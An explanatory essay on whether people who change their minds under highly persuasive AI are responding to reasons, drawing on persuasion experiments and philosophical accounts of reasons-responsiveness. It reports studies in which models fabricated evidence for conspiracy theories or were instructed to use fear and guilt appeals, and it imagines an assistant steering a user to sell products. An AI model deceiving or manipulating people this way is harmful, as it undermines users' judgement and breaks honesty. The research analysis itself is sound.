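# Whether changing one's mind under superhuman AI persuasion shows responsiveness to reasons

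## The question, and how a change of mind is measured

AI persuasion means changing people's beliefs or behaviour with text written by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A conversation of five to fifteen minutes with one can shift people's opinions on politics, health or conspiracy theories. The strongest models are now better at this than human experts, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that these models persuaded British participants more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour more than skilled, motivated humans can under the same conditions. It gives new weight to the old question of whether someone who changes their mind is responding to reasons.

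Suppose a woman takes a herbal supplement for sleep and believes it works. She mentions it to an AI assistant, which argues against her for ten minutes. It points out that the trials were small and that the manufacturer paid for them. It adds that people tend to start a sleep remedy in a bad week, and most would soon have slept better anyway. At the end she says she was wrong about the supplement and will stop buying it.

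Perhaps she recognized that those reasons were strong. Or perhaps any skilled arguer could have persuaded her, and she would have doubled her order if the assistant had spent the ten minutes praising the supplement and citing a few invented trials.

An update is a change in how strongly a person believes a claim, measured before and after a conversation. Responsiveness to reasons is a disposition to recognise reasons and to believe or act in accordance with them across a range of cases, though philosophers dispute how wide the range must be. Susceptibility to persuasion is a disposition to move toward whatever someone argues for, whether or not the argument is good. An update can be observed in one conversation, but both dispositions also concern what the person would do in conversations they never had, so a single update is consistent with either. Most people presumably have some of each.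 For example, someone who weighs evidence about sleep carefully may give in at once when the subject is money.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Researchers who study AI persuasion usually sort influence by what the persuader does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion as influence that works by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It defines manipulation as influence that exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. By these definitions, an assistant persuades the woman rationally if it mentions who paid for the trials, but manipulates her if it invents a trial or tells her that only gullible people buy herbs.

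The distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation matters morally. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, tie it to autonomy. On their account, a rationally persuaded person understands how and why her belief changed and comes to endorse the new one, while a manipulated person feels played when she looks back. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise treats giving someone reasons as a way of respecting them as a competent rational actor, but cautions that rational persuasion can still lead to harm and that it is doubtful whether offering false reasons counts as rational persuasion.

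El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation can be hard to separate in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. Jones and Bergen find selective use of facts a harder case. An assistant might write only true sentences, yet describe three real trials that found no effect and leave out two that did find one. Manipulation is also hard to define. According to *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), influence need not be hidden to be manipulative, and the rival definition, that manipulation bypasses rationality, is too broad. People often accept what others tell them without conscious reasoning, and ordinary testimony is hardly manipulation.

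A more basic difficulty is that the distinction describes the assistant's conduct, while the question is about the woman with the supplement. She might hear only sound arguments and give way because she gives way to anyone who sounds confident. And even a careful person might change her mind over a fabricated trial that she couldn't check. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that persuasion can work through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate, which leaves open whether she does evaluate them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion so that it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. That seems right, but it means nobody can tell from the assistant's messages alone whether rational persuasion took place.

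### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from variations on one experimental design. Participants first read a claim and rate their belief in it, or agreement with it, from 0 to 100. In the conspiracy theory experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 0 meant "definitely false", 50 "uncertain" and 100 "definitely true". Hackenburg and colleagues, who asked about British policy questions, averaged three such items so that a slip on one would matter less.

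Researchers also choose whose ratings to keep. Costello and colleagues kept only people who started strictly between 25 and 75, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many psychological respects, and those differences would have confounded a comparison between arguing for a theory and arguing against it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, were trying to talk people out of beliefs and dropped anyone who started below 50. An average from either study therefore covers only people whose starting ratings fell within the chosen range.

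Next, a computer randomly assigns each participant to a condition. With enough participants, the groups will have about the same mix of trusting, stubborn and well-informed people, so a later difference between the groups can be attributed to the conversation.

The model gets instructions that the participant does not see. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reproduces a prompt that instructed ChatGPT to persuade people of the consensus view of academic economists. It included the line "Strategically select your arguments, tone, and style to maximize persuasiveness." The researchers also forbade the model to fabricate evidence. Even this fairly scrupulous instruction puts tone and style on a level with argument, so an experiment of this kind tests a mixture of reasons and other influences.

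The two parties then converse by text. In the policy experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations ran for two to ten turns and lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a human or a machine. After the conversation, the participant rates the same claim again.

The second rating means little without a comparison, since people asked the same question twice do not always give the same answer. Hence the control group, whose members typically chat with a model about something unrelated. The effect of persuasion is then the average change in the persuaded group minus the average change in the control group:

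effect = (after − before, persuaded) − (after − before, control)

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), for example, participants who debated a conspiracy belief about COVID-19 with a chatbot they knew to be an AI lost 7.06 points of confidence on average, while the control group gained 0.82. The estimated effect is the difference, 7.88 points. Hackenburg and colleagues use a regression that predicts the second rating from the first, the issue and the condition, but the logic is the same.

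Some studies have no control group of this kind, so their results mean something different. Costello and colleagues left one out because control participants in earlier work had hardly changed their views. They compared people whose model argued for a theory with people whose model argued against one.

Akbulut and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, ran the experiment closest to the case of the woman and her herbs. Participants chose a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and read about two invented supplements, one of them stronger but with a greater risk of side effects. They rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the choice with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had instructed to favour one product. The rest turned over cards with reviews, supposedly from a focus group, that also favoured one product. Participants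 then rated their preference again, and the researchers counted a "flip" when someone crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or the cards favoured. Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison measures how much a conversation adds to biased reviews, which is less than the whole effect of persuasion. The model produced more flips than the cards only when the researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics. The groups did not differ reliably in how often participants chose to give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement, or to consult a health adviser about it.

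### What the rating records

The first worry about these ratings is that participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the effect of the AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). They argue that such compliance alone can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. This is convincing for the remaining 1.9 points, but we can't tell from the follow-up whether the other 11 were real changes of opinion that faded or just compliance. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported earlier experiments in which a larger share of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42%, remained after one month. Compliance is unlikely to explain all of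 this, so the immediate figures probably do include some real change of opinion.

The headline figures are averages, which makes it harder to tell whose opinion changed. In the study by Ballot and colleagues, belief fell by a mean of 7 points with a standard deviation of nearly 17, so some people's belief fell a great deal while other people's hardly changed or rose. Twelve per cent crossed the midpoint from belief to doubt, against fewer than 1% of the control group. The woman who drops her supplement after ten minutes would be among that 12%. She would also be unusual in the study by Boissin and colleagues, which included non-conspiracy beliefs that most experts would reject, such as pseudoscientific claims. Confidence in those beliefs fell by about 5 points.

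The size and direction of a change in belief, even a large one, don't show what caused it. One participant in the experiments by Costello and colleagues rated a claim about government chemtrails at 49, then at 99 after a model argued for it with fabricated evidence, and finally at 10 after a second conversation rebutted the fabrications. These ratings could come from a person who agrees with whoever spoke last. They are also roughly what we would expect from a reasonable person who took the evidence at face value and then learned that it was false.

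The size of an effect also does not show which kind of influence produced it. Akbulut and colleagues also ran their experiment on public policy questions, where they counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the model's messages. The model used these tactics in 30.3% of responses when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. Both versions changed people's minds more than the cards did, and there was no reliable difference between the two. The researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative" because either kind of influence may change a belief.

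A better control group would not fix this. The control group estimates what people would have believed, as a group, if nobody had argued with them. The two readings of the supplement case differ on what one woman would have believed if the assistant had argued badly or for the other side. In the standard design, each participant has one conversation about the claim before the second rating, so researchers can't observe what that same person would have believed after a different conversation.

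### Reading the reply

The question matters in practice to anyone who designs an assistant. Suppose the woman asks the assistant to order a year's supply of the supplement and cancel her appointment at a sleep clinic. This may be a settled choice of her own, or she may be repeating an advertisement. The assistant could try to find out by offering her reasons against the plan and seeing how she responds. If giving reasons respects a person's autonomy, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* holds that it generally does, this test seems fairly harmless, because it appeals to her judgement and leaves the decision with her. But a person or a program then has to interpret her reply.

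If she yields to the assistant but would have yielded to anyone, her yielding doesn't show that the original plan was never really hers, or that the new one is. In that case the assistant has only replaced the advertiser's influence with its own, which happens more easily the more persuasive the assistant is.

If she holds firm instead, she may have considered the reasons and found them weaker than her own, or she may have taken in nothing. An assistant that treated her refusal as a sign of poor judgement would leave her no way to show good judgement except by agreeing with it, and it would learn no more by treating every refusal as a considered choice. Much depends on what else she says. She might explain that she has stopped taking the supplement twice before and slept worse both times. That isn't conclusive, but it is a reason, and it bears directly on the argument about bad weeks. The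 standard experiment would record her answer only as a second rating close to the first.

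## What responsiveness to reasons requires

The most detailed account of responsiveness to reasons comes from the debate about free will. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person has enough control over an action to be fairly held responsible for it only if the action comes from a mechanism that is her own and is "moderately reasons-responsive". Their account is not about persuasion, but it separates abilities that people usually lump together when they say that someone listens to reason. It also includes a claim that, if true, would mean a single change of mind could show a good deal about a person's responsiveness to reasons.

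### Mechanisms and what they respond to

A mechanism, in this account, is the way a choice comes about. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, contrasts ordinary practical reasoning with direct electronic stimulation of the brain. The woman with the sleep supplement might have given it up because she weighed the evidence, because she tends to go along with anyone who sounds well informed, or because ten minutes of argument had worn her out. These are different mechanisms, and we can't tell which one led her to give it up from her saying that she was wrong.

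Fischer and Ravizza look at the mechanism because they think a person can control what she does even when she could not have done otherwise. In Fischer's example, a driver steers his car to the right, unaware that the steering is faulty and would have taken the car to the right whatever he did. Since he never tries to turn left, the fault makes no difference, and he guides the car just as he would a sound one. Similarly, in Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments, someone stands ready to interfere with a man's brain if the man shows any inclination to choose differently, but never needs to.

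Similarly, suppose the assistant had a hundred more arguments in reserve and would have gone on until the woman gave in. She would then have dropped the supplement either way. But if the point about bad weeks convinced her on its merits, the unused arguments played no part in changing her mind. So even if nobody could hold out against a superhuman persuader for long, people who changed their minds early could still have done so for good reasons. Whether they were responding to reasons depends on how the process that actually changed their minds would have worked on other material.

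Fischer and Ravizza divide that question in two. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise which considerations are reasons and how strong they are, and reactivity is the capacity to change belief or action accordingly. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the exact conditions. A mechanism is regularly receptive if there are possible scenarios in which

- the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise,
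- the same kind of mechanism operates, and
- she recognises that reason,

and if these scenarios together form an understandable pattern. Their illustration is someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. We ask whether he would have recognised a price of $5 million as sufficient reason not to buy. If he would, but would have seen nothing wrong with $6 million, he hasn't grasped what the price has to do with the decision. Fischer and Ravizza would have an imaginary interviewer, who knows the person's values and beliefs, judge whether the pattern makes sense.

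They require much less of reactivity. A mechanism is weakly reactive if, in at least one possible scenario, however far-fetched, the same kind of mechanism operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise *for that reason*.

The asymmetry is deliberate, because if control required acting on every sufficient reason, nobody who knowingly had one drink too many would be in control. But a single scenario can't be enough for receptivity too. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who passes that weaker test, though intuitively this doesn't make him responsible. Adding scenarios doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. In *Reasons Reactivity and Incompatibilist Intuitions* (2005), McKenna imagines that Edwina, who helps Edward, would have refused only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles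 song or had smelled of garlic. These three scenarios don't make her seem any more rational than one would.

For the woman with the supplement, regular receptivity would mean that she consistently treats small trials as weak evidence, and a trial with ten participants as weaker than one with forty. Weak reactivity would mean only that some reason, in some scenario, could get her to stop taking the supplement.

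### Is reactivity "all of a piece"?

Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism to react in only one scenario because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any. On their view, someone who fails to react on a given day had the capacity to react but didn't use it.

This view appeals to anyone studying persuasion because it lets them learn something general about the woman from one conversation. If she has once changed her mind because of a reason, she has shown that she can do so for any reason she recognises.

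Alfred Mele objected to Fischer and Ravizza's account with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years and makes him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred is even more afraid of fire than of going out, and if his house had been burning that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. Since he would react to a sufficient reason in at least one scenario, the account seems to imply that he is responsible for staying at home.

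Fischer and Ravizza accepted this result in *Replies* (2000). They argued that Fred's urge to stay inside is strong but not irresistible, so he differs importantly from someone whose brain a scientist controls like a marionette. They would call him responsible for missing the wedding but would not blame him for it. They also stood by the general claim and held that Fred's mechanism could have responded even to the wedding itself.

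Fred probably does differ from the marionette in this way, but that doesn't show that a man who can flee a fire can also go to a wedding. In Mele's story, the fire moves Fred because it frightens him more than the street does. That is evidence of how his fears rank, but little evidence of whether a good reason could ever get him to act against them.

Todd and Tognazzini list McKenna, Derk Pereboom and Gary Watson among the other critics of the claim. Watson also drew attention to a passage by the writer Andrew Solomon, which Coates and Swenson (2012) quote in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*. Solomon describes a depression in which he could not get himself to the shower, and wept because this seemed so idiotic. He apparently saw the reason to shower perfectly well. Even if a smoke alarm would have got him out of bed, it would be rash to conclude that the thought of a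 shower could have done so too.

McKenna proposes requiring reactions in more than one scenario, though in fewer than are required for receptivity. He concedes that it is hard to say how many fewer. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) uses the case of psychopathy to argue that receptivity and reactivity each divide into at least two subsystems, so a person might react well to one kind of reason and hardly at all to another.

 

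Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, was later open to a stricter condition with "spheres of responsiveness", on which a reaction to something as extreme as a house fire might not count. He added that someone who can react to any reason may still find it very hard to do so in a particular situation. By 2010 he was saying that he could give up the "all of a piece" claim altogether and keep his main conclusions. The claim matters less to him than it does here, because his main concern is whether responsibility is compatible with determinism. Without the claim, we can't infer a general capacity from one reaction.

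Coates and Swenson instead treat reactivity as a matter of degree, which depends on how much a person's situation would have to change before they reacted. In their example, two friends each fail to collect you from the airport. Marcia is depressed and can hardly leave the couch, while Thomas would rather watch a film he has already seen. Both would have got up for a million dollars, but a far smaller change would have been enough to move Thomas, so he is more to blame. On this approach, a woman who drops her supplement after one modest point is more reactive than one who needs an hour of argument, but a gullible person would behave in exactly the same way.

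Even if reacting to one reason showed that a person could react to any other, one update would not establish reactivity. The definition requires the person to change course for the reason she has recognised. McHugh and Way (2022), in *All Reasons Are Fundamentally for Attitudes*, distinguish normative reasons, which support a response, from motivating reasons, for which someone responds. The small trials are a normative reason to doubt the supplement. We wanted to find out whether they were also the woman's motivating reason, but we would have to know that already to count her update as a reaction to a reason.

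### Why receptivity needs a pattern

Fischer and Ravizza never claimed that a mechanism that can recognise some reasons can recognise all of them, and Todd and Tognazzini illustrate the problem this creates with Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot see this about yours. His mechanism is still regularly receptive, because regular receptivity doesn't require recognising every reason, and it is weakly reactive. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't recognise.

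Replying that Tony's pattern is too odd to be understandable would imply that he is not responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows that her pain matters. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the account must also require that the mechanism can recognise the reason actually present.

The woman might have a blind spot of this sort. Perhaps she understands why small samples and sponsors with a stake in the result are a problem, but can't see why it matters that people start a remedy in a bad week. If that argument preceded her change of mind, her good record with the others would not show that she had understood it. She needs both a pattern of good responses elsewhere and an understanding of the argument in front of her.

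Todd and Tognazzini also consider the idea that receptivity is "part of a piece", so that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise them all. They find this appealing, but it doesn't solve their problem, because Tony could be blind to a whole type. If this idea is right, testing people would be easier, since a few questions about who paid for a trial would tell us how the woman handles information about funding in general. It would still be wise to include a product she dislikes, since people may notice a sponsor more readily when they already distrust the result.

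The formal conditions have a gap that matters more for persuasion, which is that they cover only scenarios in which the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise. Someone who accepts every argument does very well in those scenarios, because she agrees whenever somebody states a sufficient reason. Her mistakes all come in scenarios where the reason is poor, so the conditions, read literally, could count an extremely gullible person as highly receptive.

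Fischer and Ravizza surely didn't intend this. A child who calls every bird a robin gets all the robins right, but she can't recognise a robin. Recognising reasons likewise involves telling them apart from things that aren't reasons. The imaginary interviewer should also catch the problem, since McKenna describes the interviewer's job as checking that the person is "in tune" with reality. So the pattern has to include cases in which the person should not be moved. Four possible conversations about the supplement show why:

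| What the assistant argues | She weighs reasons | She yields to any skilled arguer | She never yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't work: large independent trials found no effect | Loses confidence | Loses confidence | No change |
| It doesn't work: the label looks cheap | Little or no change | Loses confidence | No change |
| It works: large independent trials found an effect | Gains confidence | Gains confidence | No change |
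| It works: the company is a century old | Little or no change | Gains confidence | No change |

Whichever side the assistant takes, its good arguments persuade both the woman who weighs reasons and the woman who yields even to poor arguments. Only poor arguments distinguish these two, because the woman who weighs reasons rejects them. But the woman who never yields also rejects them, so a test needs both good and poor arguments to tell all three apart.

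The poor arguments must also be ones she is able to recognize as poor. An invented trial that she can't check may look just like a real one to her, so believing it is not the same failing as being impressed by a label.

On this reading, Fischer and Ravizza's account implies that someone who finds good and bad arguments equally persuasive is reactive at most. She changes her beliefs readily but isn't receptive, so she isn't moderately responsive to reasons, even when she is right.

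### Wolf and the ability to get things right

Susan Wolf sets a different standard in *Freedom within Reason* (1990). She holds that a responsible person must be able to act in accordance with the True and the Good. Roughly, this means being able to see what is true and what is worth doing, and to do the right thing for the right reasons. Philosophers often call this kind of ability normative competence.

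On Wolf's view, someone who acts badly deserves blame only if she was able to do better, but someone who does the right thing for the right reasons deserves credit even if she sees those reasons so clearly that she could not have done anything else. Applied to persuasion, this implies that being unable to resist an argument is a defect only when the argument is bad.

The two accounts can disagree about people with consistent but mistaken standards. Suppose the woman grew up in a family that trusts personal testimonials above any trial. She thinks thirty testimonials are better than ten, and a neighbour's is better than a stranger's. An interviewer who knew her beliefs could understand this pattern, so the woman might pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, depending on how firmly the interviewer required her beliefs to be grounded in reality. By Wolf's standard, she lacks competence in this area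 if she cannot see what is wrong with testimonials.

Wolf's standard is harder to meet for someone who is moved equally by good and bad arguments. She reaches the truth when somebody leads her to it, but a different guide could have led her to a falsehood just as easily, so she hardly has an ability to get things right. Using Wolf's standard as a test requires the tester to know what is right. This may be manageable with sleep remedies, but it is much harder with the policy questions that Hackenburg and colleagues put to British participants. For those questions, it is more practical to check whether people apply the same standards to both sides.

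### From action to belief

The accounts so far concern what people do, while an update is a change in what they believe. Some reasons bear on both. McHugh and Way's example is that beer at the pub can be a reason to go there and a reason to believe you will enjoy it. Likewise, the manufacturer's money is a reason both to doubt the supplement and to stop buying it. The price is a reason to stop buying it but not a reason to think it doesn't work.

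This matters because the usual tests of reactivity rely on incentives. Marcia would get up for a million dollars. But if someone offered the woman a million dollars to believe that her supplement was useless, she could say she believed it and still be unable to believe it. If the money did change her belief, that would count against her responsiveness.

In *Exercising Doxastic Freedom* (2014), Conor McHugh argues that we should model doxastic freedom (freedom of belief) on freedom of intention, since neither depends on the voluntary control we have over our actions. In *Attitudinal Control* (2017), he describes the control we do have, which we exercise when we revise a belief directly for certain reasons. By this standard, the woman loses control if the reasons played no part in changing her belief, but not merely because she can't help being convinced. A person whom any argument would move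 seems to have little control of this kind, however often her beliefs change.

Belief also allows a smaller gap than action does between recognising a reason and reacting to it. Fred can know that he should go to the wedding and still be too frightened to leave the house. It is harder to see that the evidence counts decisively against a supplement and still believe in it just as firmly. People do this, especially with comforting beliefs, but most of the difficulty lies in judging the evidence. So even if Fischer and Ravizza were right that reactivity is all of a piece, they would have established the part of responsiveness that is least in doubt for belief. Receptivity matters more, and they agree that it is not all of a piece.

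In *Freedom in Belief and Desire* (1996), Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that when we discuss a question with someone in earnest, we assume that there are norms about what to believe and that she can recognise and respond to them. We therefore treat her as a free and responsible believer. People often fall short of these norms through haste or prejudice, but they still have the capacity to recognise and respond to them.

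This explains why giving someone reasons seems respectful. It also means that persuading someone doesn't confirm the assumption that they can recognise the norms. If good and bad arguments would move the woman equally, that assumption is false, at least on this subject, and the conversation only looked like an exchange of reasons. If she was merely tired that evening, the assumption may still be true, and one would have to talk to her again on a better day to find out.

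### Whose mechanism is it?

Fischer and Ravizza don't think responsiveness is enough for control, because somebody else might have installed it. They imagine Mary, a firm supporter of abortion rights, whose brain a surgeon secretly alters so that she becomes firmly opposed. Her new outlook is responsive to reasons, because she would support abortion rights again if she came to see good reason to. But they hold that she isn't responsible for acting on it at first, because the mechanism behind her actions isn't yet her own.

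A mechanism becomes a person's own, they say, when she takes responsibility for it. In Fischer's 2006 account, she must see that her choices have effects in the world, accept that she is a fair target for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment because of how she acts, and base this view of herself on the evidence in an appropriate way. Fischer was willing to drop the second condition in response to another of Mele's cases. Most adults meet the remaining conditions for their ordinary reasoning without thinking about it.

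Suppose the assistant has kept a record of the woman's earlier conversations. It predicts that statistics bore her and that she hates being cheated, so it opens with the manufacturer's money. Fischer and Ravizza would probably still call the mechanism hers. They say a person need not know everything about where the inputs to her reasoning came from, and they exclude cases in which someone implants the inputs directly or interferes with the processing. The assistant has done neither. It has shown her a true and relevant sentence that she can doubt or look up, much as a good doctor who knew her would.

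But the assistant could have used the same record to sell her more of the supplement. In that case, what she believes by the end of the evening depends largely on what the people who deployed the assistant wanted, even though she does every step of the reasoning herself. The hundred arguments in reserve can be set aside because they were never used, but this influence can't be, because the assistant's selection is part of what actually happened.

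Whether it is also part of the mechanism depends on how we describe the mechanism. We could describe the mechanism as "weighing evidence" or as "weighing evidence that someone else picked to produce this result". Fischer and Ravizza admitted in their replies that they had no "well worked-out theory" of how to tell mechanisms apart, and relied on intuition about clear cases. Carl Ginet suggested that they drop mechanisms and ask whether the agent, as she actually was, would have responded to other reasons. Fischer liked the idea but worried that specifying the agent "as she actually was" would be just as hard. The persuasion case supports his worry, because the woman as she was at the end of the conversation was someone the assistant had already been steering for ten minutes.

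A persuader could also change how she reasons, which threatens ownership more than choosing which arguments to give her. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom says Fischer holds that direct manipulation takes away responsibility, but that a design confined to the beginning of someone's life need not. Months of conversation with an assistant fall somewhere between the two. This looks like education if the assistant gradually teaches her to trust trials over testimonials and explains why. But if she relies on its summaries more and more until she stops checking anything, it looks more like a slower version of what happened to Mary.

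Fischer and Ravizza allow that Mary could later make her new outlook her own, perhaps by finding out about the surgery and accepting the result. Similarly, one could show the woman how the assistant chose its arguments and what it left out, and see whether she still stands by her conclusion. That would be better evidence of ownership than testing her on a longer series of good and bad arguments, because ownership depends on how she came to reason as she does. Mary could judge all of those arguments correctly the morning after her surgery, before she had made her new outlook her own.

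## How AI persuasion came to exceed that of expert humans

The assistant that argued with the woman about her supplement made three points in ten minutes. In the experiments that compared AI with expert persuaders, the models made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes. The number of claims seems to be a large part of why the models beat the experts, and it also makes it harder to tell what someone who changes her mind has responded to.

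"Out-persuading a human" can mean several things. A debater can win the vote of a judge who still disagrees with her. A speaker can change a listener's opinion without the listener ever acting on it, and a fundraiser can get money from someone who already supported the cause. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another.

### Winning debates

In 2019, IBM's Project Debater, a system built to argue in public, debated Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, over whether to subsidise preschools. Natarajan won over more of the audience, and support for his side rose from 13% to 30%. But 58% of the audience said Project Debater had enriched their knowledge more, while 20% said Natarajan had.

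Language models have since caught up with experienced debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates, each scored by five independent raters. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth of 21 by average score. It scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality.

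*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) reports a more lopsided result, in which its system won 85% of 20 simulated rounds against human-written cases. But the judge was a language model, so the result is weak evidence about human listeners.

A human judge's verdict measures belief only indirectly, because good judges try to set their own opinions aside. However, Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' opinions tended to shift toward the side they named as the winner, whether a human or the model had argued it. The arguments may have changed the raters' opinions, or the raters may have favoured the side they were already moving toward.

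### Changing the other person's opinion

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured the debaters' own opinions. The 900 participants debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, each arguing a randomly assigned side. Their opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and in half of the conditions the opponent also received the person's age, gender, education, politics and similar details.

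When GPT-4 had personal information about participants, their odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent were 81% higher than when they faced a human without that information. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the estimated increase was 22%, but the confidence interval ran from a 16% decrease to a 77% increase, so GPT-4 may have been no more persuasive than an ordinary person. The researchers first concluded that personal information had made GPT-4 more persuasive, but they withdrew that conclusion in an *Author Correction* (2026) because the difference between GPT-4 with and without the information was not statistically significant after they fixed a calculation error.

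The human opponents in that study had no special skill. Hackenburg and colleagues set out to find the best persuaders they could and motivate them strongly. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments (they published their plans before collecting data), in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. The models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to persuade mainly by providing information.

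| Persuaders | Experience and preparation | Average change in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations; a week to prepare | 6.9 points |
| 87 tournament winners | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion contest | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | At least a semifinal in a major international competition; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
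| 43 of the same debaters, coached | About eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI | An instruction to provide information | About 12.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten policy positions that everyone argued for. They could earn a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI, and the best of them could win another £1,000, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain why they lost.

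Some individuals could still be more persuasive than the AI, even though the average persuader was not. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, four points below the AI. Their method pulls each estimate toward the average of the person's group, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were nominally above the AI, but chance alone would have produced about 16. Someone may be able to match these models in a text conversation, but the data contain no evidence of such a person.

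### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The coaching tool let debaters argue with the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it.

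Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the AI with limits on its message length and speed. In the first experiment, the debaters' messages had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds to write, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

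Models that tie with some of the world's best debaters at a human pace are still impressive. But if their advantage came from an argument that people had missed, or from a special psychological trick, we would expect at least part of it to remain in shorter messages.

The tie also shows how much the medium matters. On the platform, human persuaders could not paste prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. People talk faster than they type, so the AI might have less of an advantage in a spoken conversation, though none of these experiments tested that.

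### Getting people to act

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, or one of 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK. The firm's team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 17.2 pence, nearly three times the canvassers' 6.4 pence.

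The exact multiple is uncertain because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect ran from roughly zero to 12.8 pence. The AI's lead over them, 10.8 pence, is more certain, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect on donations.

What gets people to act may differ from what changes their opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Of the eight strategies compared, giving information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though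 it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

They found no correlation between how much a condition changed opinions and how much it increased signing. With 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But they also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already had.

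So if the woman stops buying her supplement after talking to an assistant, whatever changed her belief may not be what made her stop. She may have doubted the product for months and needed only a little encouragement to quit.

### More claims, less accuracy

The best evidence about what changes opinions comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight instructions. Models told to provide facts and evidence changed opinions by 10.6 points on average, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than those given the basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual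 added less than half a point.

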